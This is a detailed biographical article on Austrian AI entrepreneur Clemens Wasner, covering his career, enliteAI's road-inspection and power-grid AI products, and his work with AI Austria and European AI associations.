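# Clemens Wasner, Austrian AI entrepreneur and co-founder of AI Austria

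## Education and career before enliteAI, 1994 to 2017

Clemens Wasner is an Austrian artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur. He runs enliteAI, a Vienna company he co-founded in 2017, and chairs AI Austria, a non-profit think tank he co-founded in 2018. AI Austria describes itself as a platform where people from science, business, education and society exchange ideas about AI. enliteAI is a venture studio, a company that builds products and turns them into separate businesses to grow or sell. One of its products, the road management software Detekt, was bought by the mapping company Cyclomedia in 2025, according to *Enliteai GMBH*, a profile by Speedinvest, one of enliteAI's investors.

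Before 2017 Wasner worked mostly outside AI, first on mobile phone services and then on trucks and cars. The dates for those years come mainly from an online profile and a résumé. The Org's *Clemens Wasner* is a LinkedIn-style profile on a website that publishes company organisation charts. *EFS (China) Business Consultancy Co.,Ltd. Business Plan* (Wasner Lian, 2010) reprints the résumé in an appendix. Ting Wasner Lian, who worked at the same consultancy as Wasner, wrote the business plan as a master's thesis at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. Both sets of dates presumably come from Wasner, so their agreement shows little more than that he has been consistent. The résumé has the advantage of being seven years older than enliteAI, and in 2010 nobody had a reason to make his career look like a path towards AI.

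### School, two universities and the first jobs

From 1994 to 1999 Wasner attended the HTBL Mössingerstraße, a higher technical school in Klagenfurt, in southern Austria. These schools take pupils at about fourteen and combine the ordinary school-leaving examination with five years of technical training. He studied technical informatics, the part of computing closest to the hardware, and his résumé also lists telecommunications as a specialisation. He did IT internships at Telekom Austria and Philips in Klagenfurt in the summer of 1999, and another in 2001 at the Austrian Institute for SME Research in Vienna, which studies small and medium-sized firms.

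He then studied computer science at TU Wien and Japanese studies at the University of Vienna. The résumé lists computer science as a minor, from 2000 to 2006, and Japanese studies as the major, from 2003 to 2006. The Org dates both to 2003 to 2006, so the two accounts differ on when he started computer science. They also give different impressions of what he finished. Wasner Lian writes that he studied both subjects and "holds a Bachelor's degree in Japanese studies". Neither account mentions a degree in computer science. In 2008 he began a master's programme in Japanese studies, which he was still pursuing in 2010. The later profile omits it, and he may well have dropped it.

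Wasner's two fields of study overlapped. At TU Wien he concentrated on user interface design and gave his research interest as interface design in Asia, while in Japanese studies he was interested in differences in cognition between East Asia and the West. From October 2002 to January 2005 he was a study assistant and tutor at TU Wien, where he lectured on interface design and prepared practical assessments. In 2006 he spent some months as a technical adviser to the University of Vienna, for which he made multimedia DVDs on East Asian studies and built a multilingual, database-driven website.

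His first job in industry was at Greentube, a Vienna company that makes online games, where he designed games from August to December 2002. He worked on the concept and levels of one game and assigned tasks in a team of fifteen. He also designed its "AI", the only AI work on his 2010 résumé. The word normally meant hand-written rules for computer-controlled opponents in games of that period, which have little in common with the learning systems that enliteAI later built. The Org's *Marcel Wasserer* lists Wasserer, who later co-founded enliteAI and became its chief technology officer, as a game developer at Greentube from 2001, so the two men were there at the same time, fifteen years before they went into business together.

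In August 2003 Wasner moved to T-Mobile International in Vienna, where he worked in marketing and strategy planning for three years while enrolled at both universities. He analysed customer data to improve marketing, planned strategy and budgets for the division that sold content for mobile phones, and presented monthly figures to national and international management. His résumé gives a figure of 30% a year for the division's revenue over the three years, apparently meaning growth. That figure is for the whole division in a growing market, and it is unclear how much Wasner contributed to it.

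Wasner also studied Chinese during this period. In August and September 2004 he was a trainee at Motorola in Beijing, where he helped to plan and run tests of a third-generation mobile network with the operator China Unicom, and wrote up the results for both companies. According to The Org, he returned to the city in 2005 to study at Beijing Language and Culture University. His résumé lists this as a two-month intensive course and shows that he had also completed the first year of Chinese studies in Vienna. In 2010 he rated his Japanese as "fluent conversation" and his Chinese as "basic knowledge". In December 2012 he obtained a certificate at level 3 of the HSK, China's official language test, which then had six levels.

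### Consulting for vehicle makers in Japan and China

Wasner joined EFS Unternehmensberatung in September 2006 and stayed until 2017, by far his longest employment before enliteAI. EFS is a Vienna management consultancy that built its business in the car industry. Advantage Austria, the country's trade promotion service, dates its founding to 1992, while Wasner Lian wrote in 2010 that it had been founded twenty years earlier. Three former associates of the Boston Consulting Group started it as an ordinary strategy firm. New partners later shifted its focus to research and development, which brought in 90% of revenue within two years. Most of the revenue came from Germany, and Audi and Volkswagen provided much of the work. The firm has since grown to more than 350 consultants, according to Advantage Austria's *EFS Consulting*.

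EFS advised vehicle makers on deciding what to build and for whom, settling on a concept, developing it for series production, and organising that production. Its consultants set target costs for materials and tools, worked out how many parts the different versions of a model should share, or planned how fast output should rise after launch. They worked at the client's site in small teams, usually for three to twelve months.

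Wasner started as a consultant for the Japanese business, working from Tokyo and Vienna. For one Japanese truck maker he carried out a value chain analysis, a study of what each step from buying parts to delivering the product costs and contributes. He reports that he found possible savings of 15% that could be made with very little risk. In another project, he worked on strategy and project management for a light-duty truck at Japan's largest maker of commercial vehicles. He identified risks in the truck's development and funding, worked on the product range and the start of production, and planned how to reduce the truck's cost and weight.

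In the spring of 2008 he became head of a new Japanese branch. Wasner Lian credits him with initiating it and handling the legal and regulatory work. The firm's owners were very reluctant to open an office abroad, and by the time they agreed, projects in Japan were already bringing in enough cash to justify the expense. But the financial crisis hit Japan hard, and the branch's profits did not grow in 2009, though two new clients were asking for quotes in 2010. By then Wasner had, by his own count, acquired projects worth more than €2.5 million. Some came through a partnership he set up with a large engineering company, which allowed EFS to offer lightweight construction work that it did not do alone.

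He also handled publicity for EFS, whose contracts forbade it to discuss client projects. Because it could not win new customers by pointing to old ones, EFS paid for its own studies and published the results. One examined the fronts of cars as if they were faces with expressions, and another dealt with parking assistance. Each study took at least a year and normally occupied two people full-time. Wasner placed this material in leading Japanese and Chinese car magazines, as part of a communication plan that also covered Russia. The Org lists further articles and interviews for the *Financial Times*, *Nikkei* and *Automotive News*. He had spent years explaining a technical field to the press before he did the same for AI.

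EFS had followed the Chinese market since early 2007 and made its first sales pitches there in May 2010. Wasner Lian's thesis is the plan for a Beijing office, with €110,000 in start-up money from the firm's president, Truls Thorstensen. The office was to focus first on makers of trucks and other commercial vehicles, a less crowded market than passenger cars. Wasner was to be chief representative, responsible for hiring, legal and tax matters, contract negotiations and running projects. Wasner Lian was to head business development.

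The plan seems to have gone ahead in some form. In *Building bridges*, an episode of EFS Consulting's podcast, two members of the firm's China office talk about the first large projects there and the opening of the site. They do not make clear what Wasner himself did. In 2010 he already listed Beijing as one of his places of work, alongside Tokyo and Vienna, and The Org gives his last post at EFS as partner and chief representative for Asia, with the regional headquarters in Tokyo. He most likely ran the business in both Japan and China from Tokyo and spent part of his time in Beijing. He probably became a partner after the summer of 2010, since Wasner Lian's plan still describes him as a branch manager under two owners.

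Speaker biographies summarise this period in a sentence. Orgatec's *About Clemens Wasner* gives "over ten years in Japan and China", and Rise of AI's *Clemens Wasner* uses nearly the same words. European Forum Alpbach's *Clemens Wasner*, from the Austrian conference's 2025 programme, gives ten years. These figures match the length of his employment at EFS, but they slightly overstate his time in Asia, because his résumé lists Vienna as one of his places of work for the whole period up to at least 2010.

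### The return to Austria and the retraining in AI

In 2025 Wasner talked about these years on a podcast of Venionaire Capital, an investment firm. The host, Berthold Baurek-Karlic, said in his introduction that Wasner had spent a decade in Japan and Beijing, where he saw at first hand how AI was transforming whole industries, and had returned to Austria as one of the country's early AI pioneers. No other account of his career comes closer to explaining why he went into AI, though the words are the host's. The explanation is plausible, but the projects Wasner had described by 2010 dealt with costs, weight and production schedules, not AI. If his time in Asia led him to the subject, it was probably in his later years there. The biographies do not say why he moved back to Austria.

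How Wasner retrained is clearer, although the details come only from The Org. In 2017 he took a course called Deep Learning Foundations at Udacity, an American company that teaches technical subjects online. Deep learning, the method behind most of modern AI, uses a network of many simple computing units that learns a task from examples. In 2017 and 2018 he took a second Udacity course, in artificial intelligence, which was broader and included older techniques such as search and planning. Udacity calls these courses nanodegrees. They are paid courses that last some months, with video lectures and programming projects marked by reviewers, and lead to a company certificate, not an academic degree.

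A course like this can teach someone who already programs to build and train a small model and to judge a specialist's proposals, but it does not make them a researcher. That may have been the right amount of training for a former consultant about to sell AI projects to companies. The Org says that Wasner "pursued" the two nanodegrees, but not that he finished them.

Wasner's profile does record that he completed the third course, the Founders Track of Y Combinator's Startup School, in 2017. Y Combinator is a Californian firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. Startup School is its free online course on how to start a company, and founders on the Founders Track received advice from a mentor as well as the lectures. Y Combinator takes a stake in each company admitted to its separate main programme, so the Startup School entry does not mean that it ever invested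 in enliteAI. Wasner and Wasserer founded enliteAI that same year, so Wasner was still studying AI when he started running a business in the field.

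## Founding and running enliteAI, 2017 to 2026

Wasner became chief executive of the new company, but Wasserer had the stronger technical record. He had headed Greentube's 3D department and later worked there as a technical lead. He held a bachelor's degree in computer science from TU Wien, where he returned in 2009 to study computational intelligence. For 2017, The Org lists a deep learning summer school in Bilbao and the same Startup School track that Wasner took.

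At first enliteAI was a consulting business. In an undated profile on the job site devjobs.at, the company offers to advise clients in different industries on AI strategy, build prototypes and carry out whole projects. This was close to Wasner's earlier work at EFS, but focused on AI. From its first year the company also published the Austrian AI Landscape, an overview of the country's AI companies and institutions.

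Wasner dates enliteAI's switch from consulting to software products to 2020. In AIN.UA's *Austrian EnliteAI raises €2M in a seed round* (2023), he calls it "a hard-pivot into product development", made as the first wave of Covid arrived. The company concentrated on Detekt and on power grids, then spent three years becoming a software-as-a-service business, selling subscriptions to its programs. Founders tend to remember such changes as sharper than they were, and Wasner was speaking on the occasion of a funding round, but the dates roughly support his account. The City of Vienna presented a trial with enliteAI in November 2020, the company set up a public code repository for its own AI toolkit in February 2021, and its power grid team came third in an international contest later that year.

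### Detekt: from street images to a map of road damage

Vienna began to photograph its streets systematically in 2017. A car with calibrated cameras covered 4,200 kilometres in 77 days and took pictures every three metres, about 30 million in all, with a positional error below ten centimetres. Lothar Eysn of the city's surveying department reports in *City of Vienna's activity in large scale Mobile Mapping* (2021) that people first went through the images with some software support and recorded more than 100,000 traffic sign positions. The city then tried to automate the job.

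*Wien gibt Raum* (2020), a set of City of Vienna slides that credits enliteAI alongside two city departments, explains the method. A city official presented it at an online event run by Cyclomedia, which bought Detekt five years later. For the trial, one person first spent two weeks outlining 6,323 objects in the images and assigning each to a class in the official sign catalogue. Two neural networks were then trained on these examples. One estimated the probability that each pixel of an image belonged to a traffic sign. The other identified each likely sign from a small cut-out of the image around it.

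That locates a sign within a picture, but a city needs to know where it is on the street. Because the survey data include the camera's position, the program could calculate a three-dimensional coordinate for the sign from each picture. A sign that appeared in several pictures produced a cluster of nearby points, which the program treated as one object. In the trial it located the signs but classified only some of them.

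Detekt extended this approach to the road surface. According to Detekt's *Advanced Object Detection in Mobile Mapping Data*, an undated sales presentation, the software recognises more than twenty types of road defect. It then maps each detection to real-world coordinates, merges duplicate detections, and rates the pavement's condition by the local standard. A road department can load the results into its own mapping software, match them against its existing inventory, or compare them with an earlier survey. Detekt could use images from different makes of survey vehicle, which mattered because cities buy their images from different suppliers.

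In *AI Road Inspection*, an entry in Geo-matching's online catalogue of surveying products, the company advertised over 98% accuracy for road signs in Vienna and delivery of processed data within 72 hours. It gave no details of the accuracy test. Eysn's estimate was a little lower, that a well-trained system could exceed 95% in both completeness (the share of real objects it finds) and correctness (the share of its detections that are right). The company's claim is therefore believable for signs, which have standard shapes and colours. Cracks and worn asphalt are harder to recognise, and the company published no comparable figure for them in either document.

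Vienna was the main reference customer. According to Detekt's presentation, the network covered there was more than 5,000 lane kilometres. Hartmann (2023), in *IoT Uses Cases und KI in der Stadt Wien*, reports that the city used AI models to find, classify and locate signs, road markings and surface damage, and that it kept the anonymised images in its own data centre. Hartmann does not name the supplier, but the description closely matches Detekt's functions.

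The City of Vienna won the digital category of a European public sector award for reforming how it handles permits for the use of public space, according to *Vienna provides space (Wien gibt Raum)* by EIPA, the award's organiser. In the presentation, Detekt incorrectly claims that it won the award together with the city in 2021, as Europe's most innovative public sector solution. Street images were one part of the reform, which replaced 37 separate computer systems, but EIPA mentions neither Detekt nor enliteAI.

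### Relieving overloaded power lines

enliteAI's other product dealt with a problem that has grown with wind and solar power. Every transmission line has a limit on how much power it can carry. On a windy day the line from the wind farms to distant consumers may exceed it, and grid operators usually respond by throttling the wind farms and paying a fossil-fuelled plant elsewhere to produce more. Adjusting power plants in this way, called redispatching, is expensive and raises emissions.

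Operators can also change the route power takes. Lines, generators and consumers meet at substations, where by default they all connect to one busbar, a conductor that joins everything attached to it. If the operator moves some of them to a second busbar, the substation splits into two nodes, and power can no longer pass directly between them. The current redistributes over the remaining paths, and the right split reduces the load on the overloaded line. This method uses existing switches and doesn't require any power plant to change its output.

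The hard part is finding the right switching action. The simulated grid in the team's 2022 paper, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger et al.), has 118 substations and 186 lines, which allow 72,958 switching actions and up to 2^532 configurations. The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. They adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

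While the grid is safe, the program only restores the default connections. When a line gets close to its limit, a neural network rates 2,000 switching actions that the team selected beforehand because they helped most often. During training, the program tries the promising actions in a grid simulator, then promising follow-ups to each, building a tree of possible futures. It chooses the action that keeps the grid stable longest. The network learns to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from better guesses.

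The reward for each time step is r = exp(−u − 0.5n), where n is the number of lines out of service because of an overload or the program's own switching, and u measures the strain on the remaining lines. If no line is overloaded, u is the load on the fullest line minus 0.5, with a load of 1 as full capacity and zero as the minimum for u. If any lines are overloaded, u is found by subtracting 0.5 from the load on each overloaded line and adding the results. With no lines out of service, the reward is about 0.67 when the fullest line runs at 90%, 0.50 when one line is at 120%, and 0.25 when two lines are at 120%.

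DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The enliteAI team used 64 processor cores and one graphics chip. They stopped each search once it had found enough workable solutions, and they replaced AlphaZero's learned judgement of positions with a simple assumption that the current reward would continue for a while. With this hardware, the assumption worked better than training a network to judge positions.

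Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 520 simulated weeks in which lines also failed at random. The middle column below gives the share of time steps that the grid survived, and the last column gives the average power that operators would have had to adjust at each step.

| Method | Steps survived | Redispatching and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | none |
| Redispatching and curtailment only | 74.5% | 988.6 MW |
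| Switching only, best of the network's top 25 suggestions | 65.3% | none |
| Switching only, full search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | none |
| Switching combined with redispatching and curtailment | 82.1% | 396.2 MW |

Switching alone did worse than the conventional measures, unless the program had knowledge of the future, which no operator has. Combining the two worked best and required 60% less adjustment of power plants and wind farms. enliteAI has used the 60% figure since, but the grid was simulated, and the conventional method was a fast approximation rather than a system that a real operator uses. With a better conventional method, the reduction might have been smaller.

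The same approach won the 2022 edition of "Learning to Run a Power Network", an international contest organised by the French grid operator RTE and the research institute EPRI. A year earlier enliteAI had come third, working with the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) Linz. Wasner is not among the paper's five authors, who include Wasserer, so Wasner presumably contributed to the win as the manager who kept the work funded.

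In November 2022 enliteAI and the university received the VERENA, a special prize sponsored by the electricity company VERBUND within Austria's State Prize for Innovation. JKU's *The Power Grid 4.0 Project Presented with a State Innovation Award* names AI researcher Sepp Hochreiter as the university's representative in the project. VERBUND's *“Self-healing electricity grid” awarded the 2022 VERENA Award* (2022) describes a system that identifies problems in real time and can start countermeasures. In the team's own, more modest demonstration, the system showed a human operator a ranked list of switching options in under a second, on a simulated grid, and left the decision to the operator.

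The contest entry was built around Maze, also called MazeRL, enliteAI's open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning. A developer describes a problem as a simulation with possible actions and rewards, and Maze provides the tools for training a program on it. According to Analytics India Magazine, Maze supports several learning programs acting in the same simulation, as well as custom neural networks, including ones that work on graphs such as a power grid. RepositoryStats' *enlite-ai / maze* dates the public code repository to 11 February 2021. Maze never gained a large following. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 285 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by December 2025.

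### Seed funding and the change to a venture studio

In December 2023 enliteAI announced a €2 million seed round. Speedinvest led it jointly with Breeze Invest, an Austrian investment boutique, and Floyd Ventures, which AIN.UA describes as an American real estate investor. enliteAI's profile on the website of Enlit, which organises energy trade fairs, dates the round to October 2023 and omits Floyd. The parties probably signed in October and waited two months to publicise the deal. Tech.eu's *Artificial Intelligence specialized in Reinforcement Learning and Computer Vision/geoAI*, a funding database entry from August 2026, lists no other round.

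The company's description of itself changed around this time. Detekt's presentation still described it as a "seed-stage startup" with a team of 20, and Orgatec also calls it a start-up. The Enlit profile, written after the round but apparently before the sale of Detekt, describes it as a venture studio. The company had also joined Speedinvest's MicroGP programme, which is meant to produce new venture capital firms and venture studios.

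The new label suited enliteAI's two existing products. They shared a team and some methods but hardly any customers, because Detekt was for road departments and the grid software was for electricity companies.

### The sale of Detekt and the 18-month claim

On 20 August 2025 Cyclomedia, a Dutch company that photographs streets across Europe and North America for governments and businesses, announced that it had acquired Detekt. Cyclomedia already had the images and wanted better software to analyse them. It also took on Detekt's engineers, although Cyclomedia (2025) does not give their number. Neither the announcement nor the trade press report, GIM International's *Cyclomedia expands AI capabilities through Detekt acquisition*, gives a price, so readers cannot tell from them how large a success the sale was or how much of the €2 million the investors recovered.

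In the announcement, Wasner appears as "CEO & Founder of Detekt" and speaks of being excited to join Cyclomedia. He was probably speaking for the business and its staff rather than announcing his own change of employer, since his 2026 biographies list him as CEO of enliteAI and mention no role at Cyclomedia. He may have helped with the handover for a time.

According to the same biographies, the exit, the sale that let investors cash in, came 18 months after investment. This figure appears in a speaker profile from WeAreDevelopers, a conference for programmers, and in European Forum Alpbach's 2026 programme. The published dates do not support it, because the sale was announced about 22 months after October 2023 and about 20 months after the round was announced. The figure could still be right if the investors paid in after October or if the parties agreed on the sale in spring 2025, but no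 published date shows either.

The 18-month figure leaves out Detekt's earlier development, which matters more than a difference of a few months. Volpi Capital's *Cyclomedia, a Global Leader in Geospatial Data Solutions, Acquires Detekt* (2025), a fuller version of the announcement from Cyclomedia's investor, states that enliteAI founded Detekt in 2023. By Wasner's account, the company was already working on it in 2020. Counted from then, Detekt took about five years to build and sell. The 18 months are how long the investors waited, but a reader could easily mistake them for the time the studio needs to create a business.

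### Work since the sale

With Detekt gone, enliteAI has concentrated on power grids. According to its page at Speedinvest, it now helps grid operators use AI agents for congestion management, with Maze as the technical base. Much of the documented work is publicly funded research. From April 2024 to April 2026, the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) supported a project in which enliteAI, the only listed partner, developed a decision support system for grid operators. According to the description in FFG's *Energy*, existing methods cannot achieve the possible saving of up to 60% at scale. Two years after the contest win, the software was therefore still far from ordinary use.

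A second Austrian project, with €509,425 in funding, began in November 2025 and runs until October 2028. enliteAI is working with the municipal utility of Kapfenberg, a town in Styria, and the research company 4ward Energy Research, which coordinates the project. The project concerns a real grid, though a much smaller one than in the contest. Local grids have few measuring points, so a utility often does not know how heavily its lines are loaded. According to FFG's *AI-State-Estimation*, the partners want to estimate the load with neural networks that account for the grid's physics, and to detect at least 90% of critical states with fewer than 10% false alarms. A reinforcement learning program, presumably enliteAI's part, will then recommend switching actions.

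enliteAI also belongs to two European consortia, both of which it joined before the sale. AI4REALNET, with a budget of about €4 million, develops AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. Its power grid software, AINETUS, became an open-source project in 2026 under LF Energy, a foundation for shared energy software, as reported in Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. The project's coordinator, Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists enliteAI as the only small or medium-sized company in the community behind it, next to the grid operators RTE and TenneT, but does not specify which components it wrote. The other consortium, AI-EFFECT, is setting up facilities for testing AI in the energy sector and has 19 members, according to EPRI Europe's *Advancing AI Integration in the European Energy Sector* (2024).

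enliteAI does not appear to have announced a second spin-off or an investment in another company since August 2025, so its record as a venture studio depends on Detekt. Another WeAreDevelopers profile credits Wasner with helping companies take AI from early prototypes into production, which is similar to the service enliteAI sold before 2020.

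## AI Austria and the European associations, 2017 to 2026

Wasner helped to start AI Austria at almost the same time as enliteAI. Wasner (2022), in *Wien oder Tirol als Start-Up Öko-System!*, slides for a start-up evening in Vienna, traces the idea to Wattens, Tyrol, in 2017 and dates the association to 2018. In *AI Austria macht mit KI-Pionier Sepp Hochreiter gemeinsame Sache* (2019), an article in the Austrian start-up magazine brutkasten, AI Austria counted Hochreiter as an honorary member from its beginnings in the summer of 2017. Both dates can be right if an informal group met for some months before anyone set up an association.

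### Founders and chair

Wasner's biographies differ on whether he founded or co-founded AI Austria. Rise of AI and WeAreDevelopers call him the founder, while Orgatec and The Org call him a co-founder. European Forum Alpbach listed him as co-founder in 2025 and wrote a year later that he "founded" the think tank.

"Co-founder" is a safer description of Wasner than "founder", because at least one other person has a strong claim to have founded AI Austria. The Org's *Dietmar Millinger* calls Millinger "the founder of AI Austria" and does not mention Wasner. Millinger had spent two decades founding and managing companies that made embedded systems for cars, the small computers that control a vehicle's functions. He later co-founded the company twingz and ran its machine learning. Magdalena Hauser, a board member, and Stefan Engl also represented AI Austria in 2019, but brutkasten does not identify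 either as a founder.

It is less clear when Wasner became chair. The Org lists "co-founder and chairperson" under the single date 2018, so he may have chaired the association from the start or taken over later. An undated Rise of AI biography, probably from about 2023, already calls him chairperson.

### The programme of 2018

On 9 October 2018 Millinger presented AI Austria at a meeting that the federal science ministry held with Austria's federal states. He described the aim as putting Austria "at the forefront of the Applied AI movement" (Millinger, 2018, *Bundesländer Dialog*). Applied AI means using AI methods in companies and public bodies rather than inventing new ones. One obstacle he listed was that "Austria does not know that it is an Applied AI champion". Others included a shortage of skilled people, missing networks and an economy of many small and medium-sized firms.

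Millinger named four supporters:

- Hermann Hauser, a technology investor and founder of the entrepreneurship institute I.E.C.T.
- Robert Trappl, head of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI)
- Alois Saria, a neuroscientist in Innsbruck
- Sepp Hochreiter, the Linz AI researcher who later worked with enliteAI on power grids

A longer list of members and partners included Ernst & Young, the engineering group Andritz, the technology company Kapsch, several research institutes and the City of Vienna, but not enliteAI. Millinger did not separate members from partners, so it is hard to know how many had joined.

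Millinger described several projects across the country as already under way, including an AI laboratory and an endowed professorship at the University of Innsbruck, a Styrian chapter with the vehicle companies AVL and Magna, new data science courses, and contributions to the national AI strategy that two ministries were preparing. AI Austria was young and is unlikely to have run all of these, so he was probably counting projects in which it advised or brought people together. One project was more clearly its own: a group of teachers from universities, technical schools and companies who were to recommend the content of AI courses and collect teaching materials.

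The largest plan was the AI Austria Report, a position paper on how the country should approach AI in society, business, research and education. The organisers screened more than 30 foreign reports in the first half of 2018 and scheduled a closed session for 17 August to collect comments on their work. More than 30 participants, including universities, companies and independent experts, were to contribute to the report. Millinger announced a press conference for the end of November.

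It is unclear whether the report ever appeared. In September 2019 brutkasten wrote about a list of demands ("Forderungskatalog") that AI Austria had presented that year, but did not mention a report from 2018. At least some of the work probably went into that list. brutkasten also reported that Junge Wirtschaft, the young entrepreneurs' organisation of the Austrian Economic Chamber, had taken up the demands.

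### What AI Austria recommended

*KI-Prioritäten der Jungen Wirtschaft für Österreich* (2019) gives a good idea of what AI Austria wanted, since Junge Wirtschaft and AI Austria developed its nine priorities together. They also drew on a roadshow with more than 1,000 AI developers and users.

Most of the priorities were measures that governments could take to help companies. Austria was to build a data infrastructure open to as many firms and researchers as possible, clarify property rights in data and AI models, and create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products without the usual legal hurdles. Companies were to be allowed to list software they had developed themselves as an asset on their balance sheets. Foreign specialists were to get work permits more easily, through a procedure lasting no more than eight weeks.

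On training, the paper distinguishes five kinds of worker, from researchers who develop new methods to helpers who prepare training data, and estimates that the country needs about 800 positions. It also calls for a common EU strategy for AI and at least €120 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe, with 60% of that to strengthen industrial value chains. The other two priorities are informing the public about AI and providing ethical oversight, for instance through a commission at the United Nations.

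Junge Wirtschaft was gloomier than Millinger had been. It said Austria had a lot of catching up to do and no pioneer in "deep tech", meaning companies built on new research. Both could be right, because a country can be good at using AI in its factories without producing any leading AI companies. But Millinger was promoting a new association and Junge Wirtschaft was asking for government action, so each had a reason to describe Austria as they did.

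### The older society with a similar name

Human.technology Styria's directory entry and The Org both mistakenly give AI Austria the English name of a different organisation, the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence. That society, long known as ÖGAI and now as ASAI, is an academic body that scientists at the University of Vienna founded in 1981. Ernst Buchberger presented it separately at the same meeting in October 2018. Its volunteers have organised scientific conferences, published a journal until 2009 and awarded a prize to young researchers.

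The confusion matters most for funding. FFG's *Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a public grant of €99,995 to ASAI for 2026 and 2027, with Women in AI Austria as its partner. None of it is for AI Austria. The grant does bring ASAI's work closer to AI Austria's, because it covers networking, community events and policy advice as well as research support.

### Universities, conferences and meetups

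In 2019 AI Austria agreed to work more closely with Hochreiter and the Austrian universities' conference. Hochreiter is known for long short-term memory, a type of neural network that can retain information over long sequences. The partners planned to combine their demands in a regularly updated paper and to bring a site of ELLIS, a European network for basic AI research, to Austria. Hochreiter told brutkasten that preparations for the first one had already begun.

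In its position paper, the Österreichische Universitätenkonferenz (2019) called for computing power and data for researchers, AI centres to serve as regional hubs, and more doctoral programmes. By joining with the universities, AI Austria gained some backing for basic research, which had not been its main subject.

Events have been a more regular part of its work. The Org credits Wasner with founding the Applied AI Conference in 2017, before AI Austria formally existed. By 2022 AI Austria was running it as a series with partners, and Wasner called it Europe's largest for business-to-business AI applications. He gave no attendance figures, and such a narrow claim is hard to check.

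The association also holds smaller meetups where practitioners show each other what they have built. The page for AI Austria's Innsbruck group lists a "Clemens W.", almost certainly Wasner, among the organisers. AI Austria also advertised an evening on generative AI with the software company Red Hat and the IT company NTS at NTS's offices in Vienna. The previous event had filled up within a week.

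The lawyer Jeannette Gorzala has done much of AI Austria's policy work. Stadt Wien's _AI Expert*innenpool_ (2024), a brochure about the city's ten AI advisers, lists her as AI Austria's chief policy officer and deputy chair of the federal government's AI advisory board. According to the brochure, she also represented more than 2,000 European AI companies while the EU was drafting its AI Act. She was also vice-president of the European AI Forum, so AI Austria's influence in Brussels did not depend on Wasner alone.

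### The European AI Forum

The European AI Forum is an alliance of national AI associations that lobbies on EU policy from the point of view of AI entrepreneurs. It began as a looser network. In *European Policy*, the German AI association KI Bundesverband says it initiated the Forum and describes eight member associations that brought entrepreneurs and politicians together at a conference every six months. According to the Forum's *European AI Ecosystem Network Partner* (2026), the present non-profit organisation in Brussels was founded in 2023 and has members from 13 countries that together represent more than 3,000 "stakeholders".

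Much of the European AI Forum's work involves commenting on EU plans. When the European Commission published a strategy for using AI in business and administration in October 2025, the European AI Forum (2025) agreed with the strategy's account of the obstacles but complained that it lacked clear measures and an overarching vision. While advising the EU, the Forum also seeks EU money through places in research projects.

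Orgatec calls Wasner a co-founder of the Forum and the Forum "the world's largest AI association". The Forum claims only to be the largest pan-European one. WeAreDevelopers and Rise of AI call him only an "active member". He may count as a co-founder because he chaired one of the national associations behind the Forum, but the Germans' claim to have initiated it suggests that he was not the main organiser. Daniel Abbou was the Forum's president in 2025. In January 2026, an unnamed board member in Vienna, possibly Gorzala or Wasner, posted the Forum's search for project partners.

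### ADRA and the €2.6 billion

ADRA, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, is more directly connected to public money. Five European research and industry networks founded it in May 2021 to act as the European Commission's private partner, according to ADRA's *About Us*. At the launch that November, Bill and Champion (2021) said in *AI, Data and Robotics Partnership Launch Event* that the Commission would invest up to €1.3 billion through Horizon Europe between 2021 and 2030, and the private side up to the same amount.

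The €2.6 billion in Wasner's biographies is half private investment and half European Commission funding. Rise of AI says he is "overseeing" the programmes, while Orgatec says he takes part in developing them. Orgatec's description is much more accurate, because ADRA's directors do not control the private investment and the Commission awards its half through calls for proposals.

Under ADRA's *Articles of Association* (2022), the board sets out topics and goals in a research agenda, and the association works with the EU on a strategy and roadmap. A director can argue for a subject, such as AI for power grids, and it may appear in a later funding call. But Wasner was one of 18 directors, and the Commission decides which projects to fund.

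The dates given for Wasner's role at ADRA also conflict. The Org lists him as vice-president from 2021, but Rise of AI describes the post as elected. There was no election in 2021 because the founding members appointed the first board, according to CLAIRE, one of the five founders. NL AIC, the Dutch AI coalition, dates its own representative's election to 2 March 2023, and PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association* lists Wasner among the nine industry directors who joined the board with that representative.

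Wasner may have become vice-president after that vote. CLAIRE mentions a vice-president "for AI and research" on the first board, which suggests that ADRA had several vice-presidents, perhaps including one for AI and industry. The date The Org gives, 2021, may be the year ADRA was founded.

Wasner has probably since left ADRA's board. Martel Innovate's *Dr Monique Calisti elected to ADRA Board of Directors* (2025) reports a new board by July 2025, and ADRA's *Board of Directors Nomination* announced another election for 20 May 2026. Wasner's 2026 biographies from WeAreDevelopers and European Forum Alpbach include his European policy work but do not mention ADRA, and a speaker would be unlikely to leave out a current seat on a European board.

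### How independent AI Austria is

Millinger described the planned report as "Fully independent!", and Wasner called the association "100% independent" in a 2022 presentation. Neither explained what the report or the association was independent of, or where its money came from. Wasner's presentation was under enliteAI's copyright and used enliteAI's figures on Austrian start-ups.

Given its range of partners in 2018, AI Austria is plausibly independent of the government and of any single large company, but not of the AI industry. Its chair runs an AI company, and its chief policy officer founded a law firm that specialises in business law and new technology. In 2019 brutkasten called AI Austria an "Interessenvertretung", a body that represents the interests of a group. That term describes its policy work better than "independent think tank" does.

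This makes little difference to much of the paper's advice. The universities, which had no software to sell, also wanted more AI training and an ELLIS site. It matters more for the balance-sheet proposal, which Junge Wirtschaft expected to benefit AI companies in particular. enliteAI, which turned to developing its own software a year later, was one of many companies of the kind that stood to gain, and there is no sign that Wasner pushed the idea for its sake. But the paper took its count of more than 40 Austrian AI start-ups from enliteAI's map, so Wasner's company supplied some of the evidence while his association helped write the recommendations.

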